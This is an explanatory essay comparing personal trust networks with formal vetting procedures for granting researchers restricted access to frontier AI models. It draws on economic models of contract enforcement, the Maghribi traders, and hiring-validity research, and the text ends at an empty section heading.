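# Personal trust networks and institutional vetting as ways of granting access to powerful AI models

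## Two ways to decide who gets access

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to most of them to anyone who opens an account, but they restrict some. A model may be unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as the people who repair systems, or a company may want outsiders to study a version without the usual safeguards. Someone then has to decide which outsiders get access. They can choose researchers whom an employee knows, directly or through someone else, or they can follow a procedure with written criteria, checks and a recorded decision. Developers have used both methods, and it is an open question which one goes wrong more often when there are more applicants than anyone could know personally.

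### What access can mean

The AI governance field still has no shared working definition of access, according to *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary by the London defence think tank RUSI of a meeting of about 40 experts. It helps to distinguish five kinds of access.

People ordinarily use a model by typing into a chat window or by sending requests from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on the company's computers. It refuses some requests, and filters block others.

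Early use means the same thing before public release, usually so that outsiders can test for dangerous abilities. Testing time tends to be short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most such tests, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

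Testers may also get versions with fewer refusals, which researchers call "helpful-only". If a model declines to write an attack program, a tester learns little about whether it could write one. For this reason, when the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received a "railfree" version alongside the final one. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for help with a cyberattack.

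Outsiders can also be given access to a model's internals. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. "Grey-box" access shows an outsider some of those numbers, while "white-box" access shows all of them and lets the outsider change them. How much this helps depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the target model's internals they could see. Queries and computing power mattered more than internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Internals were decisive for catching a developer who passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. The first layer of internals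 made the crucial difference in detecting lies by large language models. So whoever decides on a request for access to internals has to understand the project well enough to know whether that access would help.

The last form of access is possession of the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, retrain it to remove its refusals, and copy it.

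These kinds of access carry different risks, so they can't be neatly ranked by danger. A helpful-only version gives a criminal the most direct help but reveals nothing about how the model works. Permission to view the internals mainly exposes trade secrets, unless it includes permission to retrain the model. A bad access decision can therefore lead to a cyberattack in one case and a stolen design in another.

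### Structured access

Until the early 2020s, AI researchers who worried about misuse argued mostly about which models and code to release. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) shifted the debate by distinguishing the model as information, which people can copy, from the model as a tool, which people can use. A developer can allow certain uses of the tool without handing over the information. Shevlane called this structured access, a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with the system and from getting around the limits by modifying or rebuilding it.

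The argument for it was that when a developer shares information instead, the developer cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. Withholding part of the information does not work well either. Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete chatbot.

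Shevlane's list of controls included "procedural" ones, such as vetting users. A developer that did not want its model to make medical diagnoses could turn away people who wanted it for that, rather than remove medicine from the training data. The main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was open at the time only to approved users. Shevlane conceded that this approach gives developers power, and suggested that governments or independent bodies might set the rules. The paper describes suitable users only as "actors who are unlikely to misuse the model" and does not explain how to identify them.

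Bucknall and Trager (2023) then read 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what researchers needed, for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and in 26 of those they studied models they had internal access to. Academics wrote 18 and had such access in one; in most of the others they used models that anyone could download. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that access often determined which projects went ahead. One said that a lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

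Bucknall and Trager proposed giving deeper access to researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements, and having a board independent of the company's own research assess each project. They admitted that choosing fair criteria for each level of trust would be hard. Both papers describe an earlier situation, and formal programmes have since multiplied. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares ten that served academic and nonprofit researchers in September 2026. But a developer that wants to admit trustworthy people still needs a way to identify them.

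### One applicant, two routes

In a personal trust network, access depends on being known to or recommended by existing members. Recommending someone is called vouching. Institutional vetting is a procedure with written criteria, checks, a recorded decision, and rules for renewing or withdrawing access.

Ilse Marten, an invented applicant, teaches computer science at a small college. She has a good plan for measuring how much a model helps people find software flaws, and she needs a version that refuses fewer requests. Nobody at the AI companies has heard of her, and none of her colleagues is well known.

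Under personal trust, Marten begins by looking for someone to write to. A commenter under the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* recalled that outsiders could once get the raw version of GPT-4, before its later training, "by sending a slack message". That is easy for anyone who shares a Slack workspace with OpenAI staff. Marten doesn't, so she writes to a general address and hears nothing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described much the same experience in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Researchers without connections might get no reply, or a rejection without a reason, and there was "a strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. They based this on informal conversations among themselves and colleagues, which show that the complaint existed but give little evidence of how common the problem was.

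Now suppose Marten's old supervisor moves to an AI company. The supervisor once watched her keep a serious software flaw secret for six months while the manufacturer repaired it, and tells someone who can grant access about it. Marten has access by the end of the week. The strength of the personal route is that the supervisor knows how she behaves under temptation, which hardly any form would reveal. Its weakness is that the supervisor can vouch only for people they know. Before the move, nobody at the company had assessed Marten at all.

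Under institutional vetting, Marten finds a web page that lists who may apply. She proves her identity and her post, describes the project, and waits. Some weeks later, a reviewer she has never met either approves her for a year or turns her down because she has not said where she will store the results. If she is turned down, she can add a paragraph and try again. Her lack of famous colleagues need not count against her, but her affiliation could. Five of the ten programmes that Lavinda examined accepted only certain types of institution, so if Marten left her college to work alone, some could reject her before anyone read her plan. Written criteria also help impostors, who can read the same web page and assemble whatever is required.

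Access programmes often combine the two. An institution may ask applicants for references, which are a form of vouching. The difference is then that a trust network grants access on the strength of a recommendation, while an institutional reviewer checks the recommendation against other evidence.

### Four tests of a procedure

Four questions are a better guide than an organization's letterhead to whether it uses institutional vetting or a personal trust network. Does it publish its criteria, so that a stranger can tell in advance whether to apply? Does it record a reason for each decision, so that someone else can check it later? Does approval expire unless someone renews it? Can a refused applicant appeal to someone other than the person who refused them?

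Nine of the ten programmes in Lavinda's comparison stated at least one condition of eligibility, but six gave no duration for the access they granted. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the support that African AI evaluation projects had relied on and found no programme that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Researchers had to apply again, often at the provider's discretion. Having to renew access gives the developer a regular chance to notice that something has changed, but it also means that a project may stop halfway, and it gives the researcher a motive not to annoy the provider. The call for an appeal process grew out of complaints. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or any chance to contest the decision, and Mozilla's *External researcher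 access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended a fast-track appeal for researchers.

An official body can fail all four. A ministry could keep a list of approved companies, tell nobody how a company gets onto it, give no reasons, never review the list and answer no letters. It would be official but work like a private club. Lavinda met something close to this at her own university. She had won a 25-seat workspace from an AI provider, and university policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She did, and received a ticket. Eighteen days later she had no decision, no request for documents and no named person responsible, and the policy set out neither criteria nor a way to escalate. Without an approval, there was nothing to renew. This is a single case, told by the person with most at stake in it, and an answer may have existed somewhere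 inside the university, but it shows that an applicant can follow a detailed policy for weeks without getting a decision.

A personal trust network can also have formal rules. Suppose twelve security researchers share a model account and keep a public page of rules: two members must have worked with any newcomer, the group writes down why it admitted each person, and every January it removes anyone who has changed jobs. This is still a personal trust network, since a stranger cannot get in, but it passes every test except appeal. The closest documented case to this mixture is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published a list of the access OpenAI had given it. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the report, but the limit on that right rested on what METR called an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for secrets and leave the conclusions alone. METR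 warned readers not to treat the result as formal oversight.

### Four ways to fail

A wrong grant is one that gives access to someone who then misuses it. Whether a grant is wrong depends on what happens afterwards, so a careful reviewer can still make one if there were no warning signs, and a careless reviewer who approves someone planning a crime hasn't made one if that person loses interest.

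A wrong refusal occurs when the developer refuses or revokes access for someone who would have used it well. Marten's unanswered letter is an example. Wrong refusals are very hard to count because a study that never took place leaves almost no evidence, while misuse may leave logs, victims and an investigation. Bucknall and Trager learned of abandoned projects only because they asked. Any tally of known failures will therefore overrepresent wrong grants.

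An approval goes stale when the approved person, employer or purpose changes but access continues. This can happen even if the original decision was sound. If a developer approves 1,000 people, a tenth of those still in the same job move on each year, and no one checks, 271 approvals will be stale after three years. If the developer renewed approvals yearly and caught every move, the number would stay at 100 or below.

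Onward sharing happens when an approved user passes access to people nobody approved, as when Marten lends her login to a student. Programme rules can cause confusion about such sharing. One programme in Lavinda's comparison let a lead researcher add members of the lab, and five to seven of the ten, depending on how one reads the terms, did not specify who was responsible for how people used the access. The developer can at least cut off everyone using a shared login at once, but it cannot do the same to people who have copies of the weights, a point Shevlane made about shared information in general.

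### Rates and counts

"Which approach fails more often?" can refer to the rate of wrong grants or to the number of them, and the two can give opposite answers. Suppose a company approves 50 people and one of them misuses the model, so the rate is 2 per cent. Some years later it approves 5,000 people and 25 misuse it. The rate has fallen to 0.5 per cent, but the number of wrong grants has risen from one to 25. The number rises whenever approvals grow by a larger factor than the rate shrinks.

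The same arithmetic makes the two approaches harder to compare. In an example with invented figures, 5,000 people in a field want access, of whom 4,950 would use it well and 50 would misuse it. A small network admits 40 people, and a formal programme admits 4,000.

| | Personal trust network | Institutional vetting |
|---|---|---|
| People approved | 40 | 4,000 |
| Wrong grants | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong grants as a share of approvals | 2.5% | 0.5% |
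| Wrong refusals | 4,911 | 970 |
| Wrong refusals as a share of those who would have used access well | 99% | 20% |

The network makes only one wrong grant to the programme's 20, though a company that admitted nobody would make none. The programme's grants are wrong a fifth as often, and it turns away far fewer good researchers. Whether the count or the rate should weigh more depends on the kind of access. If one leaked copy of the weights is enough to do the damage, the count matters most, and 20 wrong grants are much worse than one, however many honest people also get access. If the developer can watch how people use a helpful-only version and switch off an account within the hour, 20 wrong grants may be acceptable in return for 3,980 people doing useful work.

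## What economic theory predicts as a group grows

A developer who gives an outsider access to a powerful AI model cannot see everything the outsider does with it. Merchants faced a similar problem long before software companies did, when they sent valuable goods such as pepper to agents abroad whom they could not watch. Economists have long studied what keeps such agents honest where courts are weak. Their answers help explain why personal ties control cheating in a small group but often fail to do so in a large one.

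### Why relationships get more expensive

Li (2003), in *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance*, tries to explain why East Asian economies grew so fast for decades and then fell into the crisis of 1997, starting from the cost of making people keep their agreements. Where people rely on relationships, a business owner screens, tests and watches every partner personally. This takes little preparation, but the owner can't delegate the job because what they learn about a partner is hard to prove to anyone else. The job also gets harder as the business expands from dealing with brothers to cousins, then to classmates or people from the same town, and finally to strangers. Where people rely on rules, they have to pay for legislators, courts, accountants and auditors before the first contract is worth much. After that, each additional standard contract costs almost nothing to enforce, even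 between strangers.

The same argument applies to access decisions. Suppose a developer's employees need n/10 hours to get to know the nth outsider well enough to trust them. The tenth person takes one hour and the hundredth takes ten, because by then the employees have to look beyond their own friends to friends of friends. Suppose also that a formal procedure takes 2,000 hours to design, about a year's work for one person, and then two hours per applicant. For 50 people, relationships take about 128 hours in total and the procedure takes 2,100. The procedure begins to take less time at 221 people, when either method takes about 2,450 hours. For 1,000 people, relationships take 50,050 hours and the procedure takes 4,000.

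Personal vetting comes under strain long before a formal procedure is worth designing. From the 21st person on, getting to know someone takes longer than a formal review would, but the developer has no review procedure, and designing one would save no time overall with fewer than 221 people. Limited time can also lead to errors. If the employees can spare 500 hours, they can properly get to know 99 people. They must then refuse the hundredth, however suitable, or approve someone they hardly know.

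Li thought that personal relationships worked better than rules in some ways. Two partners who know each other well can hold each other to anything they can both observe, whereas a court can enforce only what an outsider can verify. For example, Ilse Marten's old supervisor knew how she had behaved while keeping a software flaw secret, which no reviewer could have checked from a form.

Li did not expect a smooth change from personal relationships to formal rules. Newcomers and new managers make old personal knowledge worthless at once, while rules take years to gain authority, so a growing economy can pass through a period with neither. Outsiders may not notice, because the people inside a failing relationship have reasons to hide the failure. Li sketched the two cost curves but did not estimate them. The argument therefore implies that the curves cross, but provides no basis for placing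 the crossing at 221 people rather than 50 or 5,000.

### A circle of traders

In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, Dixit (2003) asked instead who still finds it worthwhile to be honest as a trading world grows. Dixit's lecture notes, *Economic Governance 2* (2007), set out the parts of the model most plainly.

Traders stand around a circle. The distance between them may be geographic, economic or social, so two old classmates can be neighbours on the circle while living on different continents. There are two rounds, and in each of them chance pairs every trader with a partner. Three things depend on distance:

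- The chance of meeting someone at distance x falls in proportion to e^(−αx). A large α means that people mostly meet their neighbours.
- The possible gain from trade grows in proportion to e^(θx), because people who are far apart have more to offer each other.
- News of cheating spreads outwards from the victim and reaches someone at distance y from the victim with probability e^(−βy). If β is 1, that is 37 per cent at distance 1 and 5 per cent at distance 3.

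In the first round, each trader either deals honestly or cheats. Cheating earns a trader more in that round, whatever the partner does, but two cheats end up worse off than two honest traders would. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The second round restrains traders, because a partner who has heard that a trader cheated will make that trader worse off.

Honesty pays if the immediate gain from cheating is smaller than the expected loss in the second round. That loss is the sum, over all possible future partners around the circle, of the chance of meeting each one, times the chance that they have heard about the cheating, times the amount the cheat would lose if they had. Most of a trader's future partners are close by. If the victim is a neighbour, the news reaches those same people, but if the victim is a distant stranger, it mostly circulates on the far side of the circle.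 Honesty is therefore self-enforcing only between people who are close enough to each other.

In Dixit's model, traders arranged around a circle can all deal honestly with one another up to a critical size. At that size, a trader is indifferent between cheating and not cheating the person directly opposite, who is the farthest away. Suppose the circle then grows slightly as people join on the far side, and the newcomers separate two traders who used to share the opposite point. Someone who cheats one of the two can hope that the other won't hear of it, which makes cheating safer. But the cheat also risks losing future deals with the newcomers, who are the most distant and so the most profitable partners, which discourages cheating. Dixit's calculations showed that for plausible values the loss of news matters more. The range of honest dealing then shrinks as the circle grows, and some people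 who could trust each other before the expansion no longer can.

A group can also pay for outside enforcement, at a fixed cost for each unit of the circle. This makes honest trade possible at every distance, but is worth the cost only when the circle is large. The table gives an example with α = 1, θ = 0.5 and an enforcement cost of 0.6. The distances at which honesty stops are invented, but the gains follow from Dixit's formula. For these values, the expected gain from honest dealing up to distance X is 2(1 − e^(−X/2)) / (1 − e^(−L)).

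| Distance to the farthest trader (L) | Honesty reaches | Gain without outside enforcement | Gain with it, after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| 2 | everyone | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| 3 | distance 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 6 | distance 1.3 | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| no limit | distance 1.3 | 0.96 | 1.40 |

The traders do worst at size 3, which is too large for them to police themselves and too small to justify the expense of enforcement. Even with no limit on size, they gain less (1.40) than the group of size 2 gained without enforcement. Dixit jokingly calls this the "anti-globalization theorem" in his notes. The equivalent for AI access would be a field where nobody knows most of the applicants any more, but there are still too few of them to justify the expense of a serious vetting procedure.

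Incomplete formal rules can make that middle worse. Dixit also considers a trader who can fall back on formal contracts after losing a relationship. Suppose honest membership of a network is worth 10 a year, cheating brings in 50 once, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, so future income of 1 a year is worth 10 today. An honest member gets 10 now and future income worth 100, for a total of 110. If the fallback is worth 5 a year, a cheat gets 50 now and future income worth 50, for a total of 100, so honesty pays. If the fallback improves to 7 a year, the cheat's total rises to 120 and cheating pays more than honesty. A developer that opened a mediocre public programme beside its network of known researchers could weaken the network in the same way, unless the programme's reviewers learned whom the network had expelled and why.

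### How fast acquaintance runs out

The circle shows how news fades, but a network can have problems sooner because its members don't know the applicants. A member who knows 150 people, all of them in the group, knows 75 per cent of a group of 200, 7.5 per cent of a group of 2,000 and 0.75 per cent of a group of 20,000.

Vouching extends this reach further than one might guess. Dixit's notes include a standard formula from random network theory. If any two of n people know each other with probability p, two given people share at least one acquaintance with probability 1 − (1 − p²)^(n−2).

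| People in the group | Share that one member knows | Chance that two members share an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 2,000 | 7.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 0.75% | 68% |
| 200,000 | 0.075% | 11% |

So in a group of 20,000, where each member has met fewer than one in a hundred of the others, a single go-between could still connect most pairs of members. This assumes that acquaintances are scattered at random, which is the most favourable case. Real acquaintances cluster, since a person's colleagues mostly know one another. If the 20,000 were divided into closed circles of 151 people who knew only each other, no go-between could connect anyone to a person outside their circle. AI researchers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, with applicants like Marten closer to the closed circles.

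Longer chains of vouching reach more people but are less reliable. A link is sound if the person who vouches is right about the next person. If each link is sound with probability 0.95 and the links are independent, a chain of four is sound throughout with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81, and a chain of ten with probability 0.60. In the other 19 per cent of four-link chains, the recommendation is no longer good evidence about the person at the end, though most of these people would still use their access well.

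That figure depends less on independence than it may seem. However the errors are related, the probability that all four links hold is between 0.80 and 0.95. It is highest when the same chains fail at every link, as when one careless circle of friends recommends everybody in it. A developer would then see fewer broken chains, but one bad circle could bring in many unsuitable people at once. The assumed probability of 0.95 for each link is generous for a long chain, since people know less about the friends of friends they recommend.

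### The Maghribi traders

The historical example economists cite most often for this is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survived in a storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A trader in Egypt would ask another in Palermo to sell goods for him, and that agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

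*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) defends an explanation that Greif first published in 1989. The traders shared news about one another's conduct, so an agent who cheated one of them could expect the others to stop hiring him. Each merchant had a selfish reason to avoid an agent with a bad name, because that agent had less future work to lose and was therefore more likely to cheat again.

Greif describes the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom others accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped doing business with him, and he complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, adds that he cleared his name but then had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. The case shows that the punishment could be severe and could outlast the accusation.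 The equivalent in an access network would be a person who is wrongly refused access and has no effective way to appeal.

The drawback of this protection was that the Maghribis dealt mostly with each other. When new trading areas opened up, they looked for other Maghribis there to act as agents, and they rarely employed Muslims or even non-Maghribi Jews. Greif counted between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents, or 1.1 to 1.8 per cent. In Genoa, where merchants relied more on courts and written contracts, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3 per cent of what went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The gap is large, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of the total sent, and because Muslims were only one group of outsiders to the Maghribis.

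Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected nearly all of this. They pointed out that Maghribi traders had formal partnership contracts, took disputes to Jewish courts and could then appeal to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They also found business ties with non-Maghribis, and argued that none of Greif's examples proved that a closed coalition existed. In the journal version (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011), they accepted that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. But the web had no clear membership and excluded nobody, and the traders combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

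Greif replied that the traders did use courts, and that the question was how much courts did to keep agents abroad honest. In the sources his critics cited, he counted at most four legal disputes between Maghribis over agents, all in Jewish courts. Edwards and Ogilvie suspected that many cases were missing because Muslim courts required documents in Arabic script, which did not have to go into the storeroom. Greif answered that plenty of legal papers about marriages, estates and property survived there in both Hebrew and Arabic script, and that it would be odd if only the disputes over agents had disappeared.

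Greif makes the stronger case about how rarely such cases appear in the documents, but it is less clear what that rarity means. As Greif concedes, lawsuits are rare where courts are useless, but also where courts work so well that nobody dares to cheat. Both sides now accept that reputation and courts existed side by side, but they disagree about how much each mattered and how closed the group was. Testing the theory's main point would require knowing what share of agents cheated and whether that share rose as the trade expanded, and nobody can calculate either from the letters.

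Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, reexamined more than 200 of the letters and proposed an explanation that doesn't require a closed group. The traders formed tight clusters in different towns, and a few people linked the clusters, so news could reach distant traders through only a few intermediaries. Bernstein concluded that such a network can support trade among large numbers of distant traders with little help from courts. If this is right, the size at which personal trust stops working depends heavily on the few people who connect the clusters. A network of AI researchers could then grow well beyond the people any one member knows, as long as those connecting people were honest and stayed in touch.

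### Paying to be trusted

Traders in Dixit's circle cannot choose their positions. Leeson (2008), in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, let them choose and was more hopeful about large, mixed groups. Leeson accepted that the threat of collective punishment fails in these groups, but argued that strangers can become socially closer by sending signals before they trade, which can make widespread trade possible without central enforcement. Leeson's evidence was trade between different groups in Africa before colonial rule.

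The signal deters cheats only if it costs more than they would gain by cheating. Suppose a newcomer must spend 30 on learning a community's language and customs before anyone will deal with them. Someone who plans to stay and trade honestly expects to earn 100 over the years, so the spending is worthwhile. Someone who plans to steal one shipment worth 20 and leave would lose money. The locals can therefore trust a newcomer who has learned the language and customs, even if they know nothing else about that person.

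Years of published security research could serve as a signal of this kind for access to AI models. Honest applicants need no extra effort, because they would have done the research anyway, while an impostor would have to spend years on it. Marten could also qualify this way without famous colleagues. But if the stolen shipment were worth 200 instead of 20, the thief would pay the 30 too. Such signals keep out only people who would gain less from cheating than they would spend on the signal, and a developer has little idea what its model is worth to a foreign intelligence service.

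### Local monitors who pass on news

A group can also combine personal knowledge with a central organization. Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, modelled an arrangement found in the diamond trade, where about twenty exchanges, called bourses, belong to a world federation. Each bourse settles disputes among its own members, whom it knows. If a trader refuses to pay an award made by one bourse's arbitrators, every other bourse displays the trader's name and photograph in its clubroom.

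The model again has traders on a circle, and the cost of watching a trade rises with its distance from the monitor. With a single monitor, the total cost is φDC²/4, where C is the circumference, D the density of trade and φ the cost of watching a trade at one unit of distance. The traders can instead divide the circle into districts, each with a monitor in the middle who reports names to a centre, which sends every name to all the monitors. If each district's messages cost ψC, the lowest total cost is √(φψD) × C^(3/2), reached with the best division of the circle.

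With φ, ψ and D set to 1, the two systems both cost 64 at a circumference of 16. At 100, the single monitor costs 2,500 and the mixed system, with five districts, costs 1,000. At 400, the single monitor costs 40,000 and the mixed system, now with ten districts, costs 8,000. The mixed system's cost still grows faster than the circumference, but at 400 it is only a fifth of the single monitor's.

In AI access, universities, hospitals and security firms could act as the districts. Each would assess its own people, whom it sees every day, and report misconduct to a central body that informs all the developers. A researcher expelled by one laboratory for sharing a login could then not just reapply through another. This would also fix the weakness of having a half-built programme alongside a network. Freelancers would need their own district.

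Dixit acknowledged that his model assumes monitors catch every cheat and everyone agrees on what cheating is. He also noted that it ignores how a local monitor might side with a local trader against a foreigner, which he thought might call for outside observers or appeals. A university has the same temptation to protect a researcher under suspicion who brings in large grants.

Monitors can also take bribes. In another of Dixit's models, a private intermediary earns a fee for keeping records of who has cheated, but could take a bribe from a customer to hide the truth from that customer's partner. The intermediary stays honest only if the fee is at least r(W − H), where r is the interest rate and W − H is the extra profit from cheating a partner once instead of dealing honestly. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, an extra profit of 500 requires a fee of at least 50 per period, and an extra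 profit of 5 million requires at least 500,000. A referee who vouches for applicants to an AI company usually earns nothing for it, so only friendship, conscience and concern for their reputation discourage them from taking a large bribe.

### Attackers who need only one chance

All these mechanisms work on people who want to keep dealing with the group. Dixit (2001), in *On Modes of Economic Governance*, made this explicit by dividing traders into three types. Honest traders do not cheat unless the rules call for it as a punishment. Opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the business they would lose. Dishonest traders live for only one period, so they have no reputation to protect and always cheat. Dixit presumed that opportunists were a large share of the population and focused the analysis on them.

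Somebody who wants a model for one cyberattack is a dishonest trader in this sense. A group of 1,000 approved users might include 900 who are honest by character, 95 opportunists and five attackers. A perfect reputation system, in which everyone hears of every misdeed, would restrain all 95 opportunists but none of the attackers. Merchants can tolerate five bad traders, who spoil only their own deals and then lose their customers, but a developer may not be able to tolerate five attackers if one of them could copy the model's weights in an afternoon.

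The size of the group does not affect whether such people are deterred. Someone who won't be in the circle for the second round expects to lose nothing in that round, however small the circle is and however fast news travels. A small network may still be safer against such people, but only because its members are better at recognizing them or because an attacker has trouble getting to know the members. A patient attacker can overcome both obstacles by working honestly among the members for years and waiting for access that makes the attack worthwhile.

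A personal trust network also works less well against misuse than against commercial cheating. A merchant who isn't paid knows who is to blame and has good reason to write to other merchants about it. The victim of a cyberattack has probably never heard of the access programme and can't tell that a model helped the attacker, let alone who vouched for them, so the news may never start to spread. Members of the network also bear little of the damage themselves, which gives them less reason to be careful about newcomers than the Maghribis had when their own goods were at risk.

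Unlike a medieval merchant, however, a developer can record what every user does, whether a friend of the founders or a stranger in another country, as long as the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer doesn't have to wait for gossip, and detection need not weaken with distance. In Dixit's model, that weakening is the main reason large groups fail. The records help only where employees can use them to tell an attack from legitimate research, and they don't help at all once someone else has the model's weights.

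The theory fits ordinary lapses much better than attacks. A researcher who lends a login to a student, or keeps using an account after changing jobs, usually hopes to have access next year too, and the fear of losing it can keep them careful. For such users, Li and Dixit give good reasons to expect that a growing network will get worse at controlling onward sharing and stale approvals unless somebody pays for central records. To stop an attacker, the developer has to recognize the danger before granting access. Li counts the cost of screening but not how often it succeeds, and in Dixit's models nobody screens the dishonest traders.

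## How accurately people and procedures judge applicants

Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring how well employers choose staff. They compare what an interviewer, a test or a friend predicted about an applicant with how well the applicant later did the job. No similar body of research exists on predicting who might misuse AI models. Hiring studies can still show how much a reviewer learns from a conversation, a set of rules or a recommendation. Research on lie detectors shows what happens when an agency screens thousands of people to find a handful of spies.

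### Interviews

The usual measure of a selection method is its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and how well they do the job, which a supervisor usually rates. A coefficient of 0 means the method is no better than drawing lots, and 1 means it ranks everybody perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the coefficient. That probability is 56 per cent for a coefficient of 0.2 and 63 per cent for a coefficient of 0.4.

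For more than 20 years, the standard figures for how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, found that many of these figures were too high because of a faulty correction. Researchers can rate the job performance only of people an employer hired. If the employer used the test to choose them, the low scorers are missing and the test looks less accurate than it is, so researchers adjust its validity coefficient upwards. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that in about 80 per cent of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, who had been hired by other means. Few low scorers were missing from those studies, so the coefficient needed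 little adjustment, but earlier researchers had adjusted it anyway. In one review of interviews, researchers took the correction from 14 of 245 studies and applied it to all of them, which raised the coefficient for structured interviews from 0.37 to 0.51.

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is a conversation that leaves the interviewer with a general impression. Sackett and colleagues combined two reviews that together held 105 results on structured interviews (7,864 people) and 32 on unstructured ones (3,125 people). The table gives their revised figures for these and some other methods.

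| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Bets won | A tenth of settings fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.23 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | −0.07 |

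Of all the selection methods whose validity estimates Sackett and colleagues revised, structured interviews had the highest validity, twice that of unstructured interviews. In one setting in ten, unstructured interviews had no validity. The revised estimates may be slightly low, because in most cases Sackett and colleagues dropped the old correction without replacing it with a smaller one. When they applied the largest correction they found plausible, the coefficients rose only to 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.21 for unstructured ones.

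An AI company employee who has a friendly video call with Ilse Marten is conducting an unstructured interview. The employee would probably learn more by asking every applicant to describe a serious software flaw they had found and say whom they told, then scoring the answers. Sackett and colleagues found that methods built around a particular job tended to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. A requirement of ten years' experience is easy to write into a set of criteria but would add almost nothing.

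The evidence is least settled for integrity tests, which sound closest to what a developer needs. One review of 23 studies implied a coefficient of 0.44, while another of 24 studies implied 0.18. Each covered about 7,000 people, and nobody has been able to explain the difference. The 0.31 in the table is the average of the two, and it measures how well the tests predict job performance, not theft or sabotage.

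None of this counts against judgments based on long acquaintance, such as that of Marten's old supervisor. In the 1998 summary, ratings by colleagues had a coefficient of 0.49 and reference checks 0.26. Sackett and colleagues had too little information to revise either figure, and both may be inflated like the rest. If they are even roughly right, people judge their colleagues well, but much of what they know doesn't reach an employer who asks for a reference. Applicants choose their referees, and few referees want to hurt a former colleague's chances.

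### Fixed rules and expert judgement

Once a reviewer has collected the evidence about an applicant, an expert can weigh it, or a rule can combine it in the same way each time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that compared the two approaches on questions of human health and behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the remaining studies, the two were about equally accurate.

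A rule's main advantage is consistency. A tired reviewer may give a famous employer great weight on Monday and hardly any on Friday. But a rule can't be used to tell whether a research plan makes sense, so people still have to gather the evidence. A developer could therefore have reviewers score each part of an application and use a rule to add up the scores. Suppose applicants can get up to five points each for past handling of software flaws, the research plan and arrangements to store the results, and need ten points in total. An applicant who gets five, four and one passes, and a reviewer who has never heard of her college can't turn her down for that reason. The one point for storage also shows where she needs to improve.

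Rules work best when people can base them on past results. A bank that has lent to 100,000 people knows who repaid and can work out which facts about borrowers predicted repayment. A developer that knows of few cases of misuse has to guess how many points to give each fact. Grove and colleagues' result is therefore good support for using rules to predict common outcomes, such as whether a researcher will finish a project or look after the data, but weaker support for using them to spot attackers.

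### What a referral adds

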